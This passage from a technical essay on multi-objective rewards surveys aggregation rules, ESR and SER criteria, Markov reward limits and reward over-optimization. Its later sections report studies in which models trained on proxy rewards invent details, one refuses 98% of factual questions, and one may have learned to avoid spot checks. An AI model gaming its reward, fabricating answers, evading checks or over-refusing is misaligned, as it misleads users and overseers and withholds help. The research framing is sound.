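| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the weighted sum, the model wrote replies about four times as long. When told only "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. The model trained with ProRubric wrote about half as much and met both.

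Several controls help separate the effect of the aggregation rule from other causes. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, while cutting the length of the replies by 42% recovered almost none. Having the judge score the whole list at once, with no explicit formula, recovered nearly 40%, about as much as the full ProRubric method (38%). These results support moving away from rewarding each criterion separately, but they do not show that taking the product within groups is the right alternative. None of these versions recovered half of the loss, so aggregation explains at most part of it.

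The researchers also edited the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how each reward changed, in points:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

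A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed each reward by about one point. With grouping, superficial mentions no longer raised the reward, as intended. But deleting the key advice lowered the reward no more under grouping than under the weighted sum, probably because many of the groups had already failed for other reasons and their scores couldn't fall further. The penalty for the needless test appeared mainly with ProRubric's rewritten descriptions and failure clauses, which add content to the rubric as well as changing how its criteria are combined.

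The harm from adding also depended on the subject. Two other language models compared replies without seeing the rubrics. On medical questions, both chose the original model's replies more often than those of the model trained on the weighted sum, in 66% and 94% of pairs. On writing and dialogue, both chose the trained model's replies more often, and on science they disagreed. A weighted sum may be adequate where strengths can reasonably make up for weaknesses, as in writing.

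### Which parts come from choices

People's choices determine different parts of these rewards:

| Reward | Fitted to choices | Determined in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| One neural score | The whole function, including any interactions | The link function |
| Text with measured features | All weights, including those on products | The list of features |
| Weighted sum of reward models | Usually each separate score | The weights and the rule |
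| ArmoRM | The prompt-dependent weights | The attribute scores (from ratings) and the rule |
| Log-sigmoid sum | Each separate score | The reference scores and the rule |
| Rubric with points, vetoes or groups | Nothing directly | The criteria, the weights and the rule |

The log-sigmoid sum, the veto and the grouped rubric all rest on someone's judgement about which failures a reply's strengths should not offset. That judgement may be sound, especially in medicine, but nobody estimated it from choices. A neural reward model that outputs a single score learns from choices how attributes combine, but the rule it learns is not explicit.

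ArmoRM's scores would allow a more direct test, like the one proposed for the kidney data. A developer could add a product term for each of the 171 pairs of attributes to an additive model with curved terms and check whether it predicts new choices better. HH-RLHF alone would provide far more comparisons per product than the Moral Machine analysis had. The main obstacle would be that most of the scores rise with verbosity, so the developer would need to collect more comparisons that include short, correct replies and long, wrong ones.

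## Non-additive objectives over chance and time

Reward models for language models score a finished reply, but a robot or a planning system acts in many steps, and chance partly determines the results. Even with an accurate utility function learned from choices between finished outcomes, the developer of such an agent must decide whether to average over chance before or after applying the utility, and whether to apply it to each step or to the totals over all steps. Either decision can change which behaviour is best, unless the utility is linear.

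### Averaging before or after applying the utility

Suppose a person values amounts x and y of two goods by min(x, y), and an agent's plan leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. Both outcomes have a utility of 0, so the expected utility is 0. But the expected outcome is (0.5, 0.5), which has a utility of 0.5. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents on several rewards at once, has a criterion for each calculation:

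expected scalarized return (ESR) = E[u(G)]

scalarized expected return (SER) = u(E[G])

Here G is the list of the agent's total for each reward in one run, and E is the average over runs. To scalarize a list means to turn it into a single number.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for each criterion. ESR fits a patient who undergoes a treatment once and cares about their own result, not the average across patients. SER fits a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about its average power consumption, throughput and delay.

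SER is easiest to justify when the results of many runs add up for the same person. If one person receives the coin toss above 100 times and keeps everything, the smaller of the two totals is about 46 on average, close to the 50 that SER implies. But if 100 people receive one toss each, each gets a utility of 0.

The two criteria can disagree whenever the utility function is curved, even if the attributes do not interact. Under the additive utility √x + √y, for example, the coin toss has an expected utility of 1, while the expected outcome has a utility of 1.41.

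Choices between certain outcomes do not show which criterion a person would endorse, because they do not involve chance. A developer could ask whether the person prefers the coin toss to a certain (0.4, 0.4). With the minimum as utility, the certain outcome scores higher under ESR (0.4 against 0), while the toss scores higher under SER (0.5 against 0.4). ESR also requires more than the right order of outcomes, because utilities that rank all certain outcomes identically can rank gambles differently, as the earlier coin tosses under xy and its transformations showed.

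### Utility of each step or of the totals

Reinforcement learning normally gives the agent one reward per step and adds up the rewards. Suppose an agent picks one apple or one orange at each of ten steps, for a person who values a basket by the smaller of the two totals. If the developer applies the minimum to each step, the reward is always 0, because no single step yields both fruits. The agent then has no reason to prefer a mixed basket to ten apples. The criteria rate four ways of picking as follows:

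| Behaviour | Sum of per-step minima | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between the fruits | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0 | 3.8 | 5 |
| Toss one coin, then pick only that fruit | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Pick only apples | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the person receives one basket, only ESR ranks these behaviours correctly.

Applying the utility to each step is right for some harms. Mertens and colleagues mention collisions, where the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of the impact and many gentle bumps do not amount to one violent crash. They argue that a single problem can involve several timescales. In their example, a company assigns three employees to three tasks involving toxic substances, and skill reduces exposure. The simulated utilities fall steeply around a daily dose of 25 and a monthly dose of 400.

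An agent trained on daily utilities mostly kept the employees on the tasks that matched their skills. By the paper's formula, ignoring random variation, the most skilled employee then receives a dose of 17.5 a day, which is below the daily limit but adds up to 525 over 30 days, well above the monthly limit. An agent trained with ESR on monthly totals rotated the employees and kept everyone's monthly dose near 400, but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. With SER, the agent rotated the two more skilled employees and left the least skilled one with a high dose. Training on the product of all three criteria led to an even more uneven schedule. Mertens and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the company needs more staff or better protection.

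The researchers call this a proof of concept. They used a different algorithm for each criterion and ran each algorithm three times, so some of the differences between schedules may come from the algorithms.

### Adding running totals to the state

Many planning and learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a situation into the immediate reward and the expected value of what follows. The minimum does not split this way, because one more orange is worth 1 to someone with two apples and one orange but nothing to someone with only oranges. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that this difficulty may be why most reinforcement learning research considers only linear utilities.

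For ESR, the developer can restore the split by adding the running totals to the state, which is the information on which the agent bases its next action. The reward for a step is then the change in utility:

reward = u(totals after the step) − u(totals before the step)

If the agent picks two apples and then two oranges, the rewards are:

| Step | Fruit | Totals | Minimum | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
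| 1 | Apple | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Apple | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Orange | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Orange | (2, 2) | 2 | 1 |

The intermediate utilities cancel, so the rewards sum to the utility of the final basket. An agent that maximizes the expected sum therefore maximizes ESR. The method works for any utility of the totals, including a Choquet integral, but only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. If each reward has 90% of the weight of the one before, the rewards for picking the four fruits in the table's order sum to 1.54, while those for picking the same fruits alternately sum to 1.63.

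The main drawback is the number of possible states. Within 30 steps, an agent that picks two kinds of fruit can reach any of 496 pairs of totals, and it may need a different action for each. With ten kinds, there are about 848 million combinations. The agent cannot visit most of them during training, so it has to generalize from similar ones it has visited.

In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe another drawback, using an agent that should maximize one total while keeping another above a threshold. The second total may pass the threshold and later fall below it, so they assume that the agent gets no reward until the end of the run, which makes learning slow. Rewarding changes in utility shortens this wait, since the developer can give a bonus when the total passes the threshold and take it back if the total falls back below it. Many steps still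 bring no reward, as in the first half of the table.

Developers often add rewards for partial progress to speed up learning. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that this can cause problems when the utility is non-linear, because the added rewards count toward the total reward and so change the utility. It suggests that they may have to be a separate objective.

The method cannot implement SER because the reward for one run depends only on what happens in that run, whereas SER depends on the average over all runs. If an agent tosses one coin and then picks a single fruit, picking an apple in some runs counts for more under SER because the agent picks an orange in others.

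### Limits on what Markov rewards can express

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. Adding running totals to the state makes a Markov reward sufficient. Several theorems establish what such a reward cannot express if the state is not enlarged.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways a designer can specify a task: naming a set of acceptable policies (rules that select an action in every state), ranking some policies above others, or ranking some trajectories (sequences of states and actions of a fixed length) above others. For each, they prove that in some environments there is a task that no Markov reward function can express. The theorem concerns deterministic policies in environments with finitely many states and a fixed discount rate.

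In one of their examples, an agent has the same two actions in each of two states, and the only acceptable policies use a different action in each state. If a reward makes both of these policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so using the same action in both states is also optimal. The task involves an interaction because the right action in one state depends on the action in the other.

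A Markov reward can express some tasks, and Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds such a reward for a given task and environment or reports that none exists. They also show that a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) extends this work to multiple rewards, which together can characterize any set of deterministic policies.

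In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study objectives that rank policies by their expected totals on several rewards R₁ to Rₖ. A Markov reward expresses such an objective if it ranks all policies in the same order, with the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount rate unchanged. They prove that a Markov reward can express such an objective only if some weighted sum of R₁ to Rₖ also expresses it. No Markov reward can therefore express the objective of maximizing the smallest expected total, unless the same reward has the smallest expected total under every policy.

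The fruit example shows why. Suppose the agent picks an apple with probability p and an orange otherwise at each of ten steps, and the state never changes. The expected totals are 10p apples and 10(1 − p) oranges, and the smaller of them is highest when p is one half. A Markov reward can only assign one number, a, to picking an apple and another, b, to picking an orange. The expected sum of rewards is then 10(ap + b(1 − p)). This is a straight line in p, so it cannot be higher at one half than at both zero and one.

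The theorem concerns the whole ranking of policies. A Markov reward can always make a single chosen policy optimal, as long as that policy uses no randomness or memory. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

This theorem is about expected totals, so it covers objectives of the SER type. Another of their theorems applies to ESR with a single reward. Suppose two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, is at least 0.5. Then one discounted sum is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant. A developer who wants a risk-averse agent therefore cannot find a Markov reward whose discounted sum is, for example, the logarithm of the original sum.

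The result depends on including all conceivable trajectories. If the environment is a tree, where only one path leads to each state, a Markov reward can produce any transformation of the original sum. Skalse and Abate object that the developer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to construct such a reward, and that it would not carry over to a different environment. Running totals avoid much of this difficulty because the agent can record them in any environment. Skalse and Abate also note that most methods for learning rewards from people fit a single Markov reward, so they are misspecified whenever such a reward cannot express people's preferences.

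### The axioms behind a single reward

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the exact conditions under which this is true. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of transitions (an observation and an action). The conditions are five axioms:

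- Completeness: for any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two distributions with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same transition t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which depends only on t.

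The preference satisfies all five if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that the preference always favours the higher expected value of u, where the empty history has a value of 0 and

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The first four axioms alone guarantee a utility function for whole histories. Bowling and colleagues observe that the change in this utility can serve as a reward, but that computing it may require remembering the entire history. Running totals are a special case in which a short summary of the history is enough.

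The two criteria differ on these axioms. With the minimum as utility, ESR satisfies the first four because it is an ordinary expected utility, but it violates the fifth. A basket with one orange and a basket with one apple both have a utility of 0. If the agent picks an apple first, the baskets become an apple with an orange (utility 1) and two apples (utility 0). The difference has grown from 0 to 1, but multiplying 0 by any factor still gives 0. Adding memory solves this problem.

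SER violates independence. Under SER, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, so independence requires them to remain equally good after each is mixed half and half with (0, 1). But the first mixture is the coin toss, worth 0.5, and the second is still (0, 1), worth 0. No reward for individual runs can reproduce this preference, however much the agent remembers.

### The dispute over scalar rewards

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximizing a single numerical reward could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. They held that this reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and that a general method will also solve the special cases. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that having several rewards is the general case and having a single reward is a special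 case of it.

Part of their argument is that a single reward cannot represent every preference. A weighted sum can miss the best compromise, as in the earlier example of the reply that was fairly helpful and fairly safe. Lexicographic preferences, under which any gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed, have no numerical representation in general. They also argue that an agent with separate estimates for each objective can adapt almost immediately when people's priorities change, while an agent that has only seen one combined reward has to learn again. Separate estimates would also let the agent explain its choices, for example by reporting that a slightly slower route halved the risk of hitting someone.

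Evolution selects only for reproduction, yet it produced animals with several internal reward signals, such as hunger, thirst and pain. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an artificial agent trained on one reward could also develop several internal ones, but they consider it more practical to design the separate rewards directly.

Bowling and colleagues use their axioms to answer the general objection that goals involve several objectives. They accept that several rewards can express preferences that a single reward cannot, but note that these preferences violate at least one axiom. Lexicographic preferences violate continuity. An objective with a limit on expected harm violates independence, because a plan that breaks the limit on its own can become acceptable, and even preferable, once the agent mixes it with a safer plan.

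How much this answer counts against multiple rewards depends on the axiom. Giving up independence is a serious step for someone who faces a choice once, but giving up temporal γ-indifference is not, because a person can reasonably want an orange more after picking an apple. For ESR, a single reward with enough memory can express any utility of the totals, so the dispute is mostly about which agent learns faster, adapts more easily and is easier to specify. For SER, a single reward cannot express some utilities of the expected totals, even with memory.

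A reader of the essay by Vamplew and colleagues raised a similar objection, asking what multi-objective methods offer beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into channels. Vamplew and colleagues answered that a suitable single reward is very hard to specify, that the best trade-off may be hard or impossible to learn from it, and that it leaves the agent inflexible. They also concede that multi-objective methods generally take more computation.

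### Probability weights mistaken for values

Both criteria assume that people weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities. Cumulative prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, assumes instead that people give small probabilities too much weight and count losses more heavily than gains. One version of the weighting function is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

where a γ below 1 exaggerates small probabilities. With γ = 0.69, a typical value for losses, a 1% chance of a collision gets a weight of 5.7%.

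A learner that assumes expected utility can mistake this weighting for part of the person's values. It knows that the robot's route has a 1% chance of a collision, so it can only explain the person's caution by making a collision 5.7 times as bad as the person considers it. This estimate fits the person's caution at 1% but not at 10%, where the person's weight is 17% and the estimate has the same effect as a weight of 57%. If collisions are rarer in corridors than in doorways, a more flexible learner could also fit an interaction between collisions and location, even though the person's utility is additive.

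*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared learners based on the two theories in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. The robot could take seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each action in each scene, the researchers simulated 50 outcomes and measured five attributes, including progress towards the goal, distance from pedestrians and the number of collisions. All the users were simulated, and they compared pairs of actions with Bradley-Terry noise. Some followed expected utility, and others followed prospect theory with either typical or exaggerated parameters.

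The learner that assumed expected utility chose better actions for users who followed expected utility, because the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters only made it less efficient. The prospect-theory learner did substantially better for both kinds of prospect-theory user. Its losses fell steadily with more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's losses stayed higher.

Tung and colleagues call their results, which come from five runs, preliminary and leave tests with people to future work. Each learner did best when its assumptions matched the rule that generated the choices, so the experiment shows how much a mismatch hurts performance but not which rule real users follow. The results also measure the quality of the chosen actions, not whether the learner recovered the right weights for the five attributes.

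A developer who separated the person's values from their probability weights would still have to choose which probabilities the robot plans with. Using the person's exaggerated probabilities reproduces their choices. Combining their values with the actual probabilities makes sense if they would regard the exaggeration as a mistake. But if they are cautious because they dread a collision, that caution belongs in the utility function. Comparisons between actions may not reveal which explanation is right.

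## What happens when the wrong shape of utility is optimized

A preference model can predict almost every recorded choice and still be a bad objective. Accuracy is an average over the options in the data, whereas an optimizer selects the option with the highest score. That option is often one whose utility the model overestimates, because an overestimate raises the score. Errors that affect few recorded choices can therefore determine how the trained system behaves.

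### Good predictions and bad choices

Suppose that 90% of the replies in a dataset are correct and, independently, half are detailed. The person's utilities are those in the earlier table, from 3 for a correct, detailed reply down to 0 for a wrong, detailed one. A developer draws pairs of replies at random and fits an additive Bradley-Terry model, which gets weights of about 2.0 for correctness and 0.9 for detail. The model misranks a pair only when both replies are wrong and one is detailed and the other short. Two random replies differ in at least one attribute 59% of the time and form that kind of pair 0.5% of the time, so the model ranks 99.2% of non-identical pairs correctly.

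When a question is so hard that every candidate reply is wrong, the model always gives the highest score to a detailed reply, which is the worst kind of wrong answer.

The 99.2% figure depends on wrong replies being scattered at random. If they all come from the hardest 10% of questions, and both replies in each pair answer the same question, then 10% of non-identical pairs consist of two wrong replies and accuracy falls to 90%. The developer would then be more likely to notice the problem.

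A linear model can fail in the same way when a person prefers balance. Suppose the person's utility is min(x, y), where x and y can each be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the fitted model is 0.51x + 0.49y. The nine options form 23 pairs with different utilities, and the model ranks 22 of them correctly. Its one error is to score (1, 0) above (0.5, 0.5), by 0.51 to 0.50. If resources limit the system to x + y ≤ 1, it chooses (1, 0), which gives the person a utility of 0, when (0.5, 0.5) would give 0.5.

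In 19 of the 23 pairs, one option is at least as good on both attributes, so any positive weights give the right order. The limit on resources leaves only harder comparisons among the options that use all the resources, which are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Two pairs of these options have different utilities, and the model gets one of the two wrong.

A curved additive model fixes this second failure. For example, √x + √y ranks all 23 pairs correctly and selects (0.5, 0.5). No choice of curves can fix the first failure, because that requires an interaction term.

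### Omitted attributes and omitted interactions

An objective can also leave out an attribute altogether. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. They assume the following:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are therefore limited, and more of one attribute eventually means less of another.
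- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The robot's objective is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes.
- The robot eventually brings its objective to the highest feasible value, or raises it without limit if there is no highest value.

Their theorem states that two conditions are equivalent. The first is that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with a utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. The second is that, for every level u, optimizing any such objective ends with a utility of u or less if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

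The first condition implies the second because the robot can increase its score even from the highest-scoring feasible state with a utility of at least u. Lowering the omitted attribute further frees resources to raise an included one, which increases the score. The states with the highest scores must therefore have a utility below u.

In one of their examples, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes. None can fall below zero, and their squares can sum to at most 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a utility of 20. If the system optimizes only revenue and engagement quality, those two reach about 7.1 each and the others fall to 0, for a utility of 14.1.

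Utility in this example is additive, so the loss can occur without a missing interaction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the theorem applies when utility is additive and the value of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

The theorem does not cover an objective that lacks only an interaction, because such an objective includes every attribute. Counting the product of correctness and detail as an omitted attribute does not make the proof apply. The proof requires an omitted attribute that the robot can lower without changing the others, and the robot cannot change the product without changing correctness or detail.

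A missing interaction can still cause a large loss. In the multilinear form of the running example, each unit of detail lowers the utility of a wrong reply by 1. An additive objective with a positive weight on detail rises with each unit instead, so the loss can grow without limit if replies can. In correct replies, however, more detail raises both the objective and the utility. A developer can add a missing interaction using attributes they already measure, if the data cover the relevant combinations, but a missing attribute requires a new measurement.

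### Interactions that exist only in the model

A more flexible model can represent the missing interaction, but it can also learn an interaction that isn't in the person's preferences. Suppose detail adds 1 to the utility of any reply, correct or wrong, so the true utility is additive. Each comparison is between two correct replies or two wrong ones, and only five compare a detailed wrong reply with a short wrong one. In 12% of such datasets, the person by chance chooses the short reply in most of those five. A model with an unpenalized product term then gives wrong replies a lower score when they are detailed. An additive model is much less likely to make this mistake, because it estimates the effect of detail from all the comparisons.

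Such errors do more harm when a search covers many combinations. Ten two-level attributes form 1,024 combinations. Suppose a thousand of them are rare and have a true utility of 0, and the errors in their fitted utilities are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of their scores is about 1.6 on average, so the search would usually choose a rare combination over an option with a true utility of 1 that the model scores accurately. The errors would hardly reduce predictive accuracy, since few recorded choices involve the rare combinations.

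Robotics would be a good field for testing whether linear or neural rewards are safer to optimize, because researchers there fit both. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) asked 42 people to rank videos, sounds and head movements that a robot could use as signals. The researchers judged neural rewards by how well they predicted held-out choices, and linear rewards by how closely the fitted weights matched the features of each person's favourite signal. These measures are not comparable, and neither tests the behaviour a robot would select by maximizing the reward. In a direct test, researchers would take the signal from the full set that scores highest under each reward and ask the same people to compare the results.

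### Measurements of over-optimization

Most experiments on optimizing imperfect rewards replace human judges with a model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced the usual design. A "gold" reward model labels pairs of replies, and a proxy reward model learns from the labels. The researchers then optimize a language model against the proxy and track the gold score. Typically, the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising, a pattern called over-optimization.

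For reinforcement learning, the gold score in these experiments follows the formula

R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the reference model, and a and b depend on the size of the proxy and its dataset. The gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). It is back at its starting value when d is e times as large, at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization.

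An experiment from October 2026 comes close to the example of wrong but detailed replies. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained two proxy reward models, one based on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.2, on the same preference data. They matched the two for accuracy, at 79.8% on held-out pairs, and used each to train language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They then asked the trained models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist, as well as 300 ordinary factual questions:

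| Language model | Reward model | Invents details | Answers correctly | Gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 83% | 41% | 10% |
| Llama | None | 95% | 35% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 35% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 21% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 2% | 98% |

The first column of percentages comes from the questions about nonexistent things, and the other two come from the factual questions. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to invented details than to honest uncertainty, and the language models trained on it learned to invent details. Those trained on the Llama reward model mostly stopped answering and instead explained how to look things up. The two reward models' equal accuracy on ordinary pairs did not predict these opposite results, because the training prompts rarely contained such questions.

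The cause may be a missing attribute more than a missing interaction, since neither reward model measured correctness well. Replies that accepted a user's false suggestion got about the same proxy scores as replies that did not, although their gold scores were 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. This error did not grow during training because accepting false suggestions did not raise the proxy score, whereas inventing details did.

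Across the four combinations of language model and reward model, 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a more severe failure in a model for legal reasoning. The model's accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points after training. It got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier errors. Its replies were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

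### Limits on departure from a reference policy

The usual safeguard is the penalty for departing from the reference model. *GARDO* (2025), a paper about image generators, points out a limitation. If the reference model produces two outputs equally often, the best policy under the penalty favours whichever has the higher proxy reward, whatever the penalty's strength β. Suppose the reference model writes detailed and short replies equally often, and the developer uses the additive model from the first example. The reply's correctness depends only on whether the question is easy or hard:

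| Strength of penalty | Detailed replies | Utility on easy questions | Utility on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 70% | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 85% | 2.85 | 0.15 |
| β = 0.25 | 97% | 2.97 | 0.03 |

The penalty slows the change but does not reverse it. Even if the policy always gave the detailed reply, its divergence would be only 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2), compared with up to about 4.5 nats for picking the highest-scoring of 256 replies. If 90% of questions are easy, average utility rises from 2.3 to 2.7 across the table. A developer who tracked only the average would therefore see no sign of over-optimization, but measuring utility separately for hard questions would reveal it.

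A small exact model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates when limits on optimization help. One of its proxies overrates rare, low-quality outputs. As optimization became stronger, the true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.67 and then fell to 0.40, so stopping earlier would have helped. Another proxy overrates an output that is already common. Even a narrowly restricted family of policies could exploit that error through a small change in policy, which led to a proxy reward of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04.

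Large errors in the reward can also make the penalty ineffective if they are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that weakening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high utility if the reward's errors are light-tailed (very large errors are extremely rare). If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with no more utility than the reference model. The reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed.

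The form of an interaction term can affect how large the errors are. The product of three independent, normally distributed attributes is heavy-tailed, while their minimum is light-tailed, so a wrong coefficient on a three-way product could cause very large errors. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 avoids this problem.

How much departure is reasonable also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of possible replies are independent and normal with standard deviation s. They prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

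s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, the second term allows a gain of up to 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data thus raises the limit by only 37%. Allowing more divergence than about log(pM) risks over-optimization without any prospect of a larger gain.

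Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score grew roughly as √(log M), although log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. The theory treats the rewards of different replies as independent, so a comparison gives no information about replies outside it. A model based on attributes can do better if its assumptions about how they combine are right, because each comparison then also gives information about other replies that share those attributes.

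### Ensembles and abstention

An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by taking their average or lowest score. This can reduce errors caused by having too little data. In the example of a thousand rare combinations, averaging four models with independent errors halves the standard deviation of the error, and the highest score falls from 1.6 to 0.8. The accurately scored option with a utility of 1 would then usually win.

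An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members share. If every member is additive and learned from mostly correct replies, they all score wrong replies higher for being detailed. An ensemble that includes both additive models and models with interaction terms would be more likely to reveal the problem, because its members could score detailed wrong replies differently.

Experimental results are mixed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is an early study of this approach. In Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), averaging several reward models did little better than using the most recent one alone, though taking the average or minimum became more useful with larger reward models. Wang and colleagues trained a language model on the lower of the Qwen and Llama scores. Two AI judges preferred its replies to those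 of the untrained model 61% of the time, compared with 67% when the model was trained on the Qwen score alone. The replies also became much longer.

A more cautious way to use disagreement is abstention, where the system follows the objective only if all plausible utility functions agree, and otherwise keeps its original behaviour or asks a person. If additive and interacting models disagreed about detail in wrong replies, the system would keep writing detailed and short ones equally often, so its utility on hard questions would stay at 0.5 instead of falling towards 0.

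The cautious learning methods described earlier predict in this way, but their tests measured prediction accuracy, not the results of optimizing those predictions. The methods also keep only the simplest models that fit, so if the data contained no comparisons between wrong replies, an additive model could fit and the method might confidently favour detail everywhere. A developer who trains the language model itself to abstain must also reward abstention carefully, as shown by the Llama experiment, in which the model left 98% of factual questions unanswered.

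### New questions about what the optimizer selects

The most direct remedy is to ask people about the optimized system's replies. Wolf and colleagues simulated this over four rounds. In each round, a gold model labelled pairs of replies from the latest language model, then the researchers trained a new reward model and optimized against it.

Over-optimization shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and most methods improved little after the third round. Keeping all the earlier comparisons and restarting each round from the original language model worked best. In the first round, gold scores became negative at divergences above about 200 nats, but in the fourth round they stayed positive. Language models carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization.

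New comparisons help only if the preference model can represent the preferences behind them. Suppose people prefer detailed replies when the replies are right and short ones when they are wrong. Suppose also that the first round of training produces long, wrong replies, so 80% of the new comparisons between detailed and short replies are between wrong ones. An additive preference model then gives detail a negative weight, and the next language model writes short replies even when it is right. Another round could reverse the change again. Adding a term for the product of detail and correctness would let the preference model learn both preferences.

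A less demanding version of this remedy checks only some replies during training. Wang and colleagues checked a random share of replies, replacing the proxy score with the gold score and subtracting a penalty if the proxy had overrated the reply by too much. They made the penalty smaller when checks were more frequent, so that the average penalty stayed the same. The judges preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's in 67% of cases with 2% of replies checked, about the same as without checks, and in 71% with 20% checked.

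They also tried checking replies that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than the Llama one. This raised the figure to 73%, although the share of replies checked rose from the planned 5% to 8%. For the same number of checks, random and targeted selection were about equally effective. Under targeted checks, slightly more replies than expected fell just below the threshold for a check, a possible sign that the language model was learning to avoid being checked. The evidence was weak because the difference from random checks could have been due to chance.

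In all these experiments, the gold model could score any reply immediately, and its preferences never changed. People are slower and may not notice invented details, so asking them new questions may correct the learned model less.

### Fixed decisions and open-ended search

The welfare losses of at most 4.0% reported earlier for treating curved utilities as linear come from fixed sets of decisions. By the same measure, the additive model in the first example loses 1.3% when people choose between random pairs of replies. But on questions where every reply is wrong, it loses 200%, because it falls as far below random choice as the best model rises above it.

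This difference affects where a simple objective is acceptable. A kidney allocation system chooses among existing patients. If they resemble those in the data, errors about rare combinations remain rare, and the developer can test the objective on real lists of patients. But a language model writing its own replies, or a planning system constructing its own plans, can make a rare combination common if that combination scores well.

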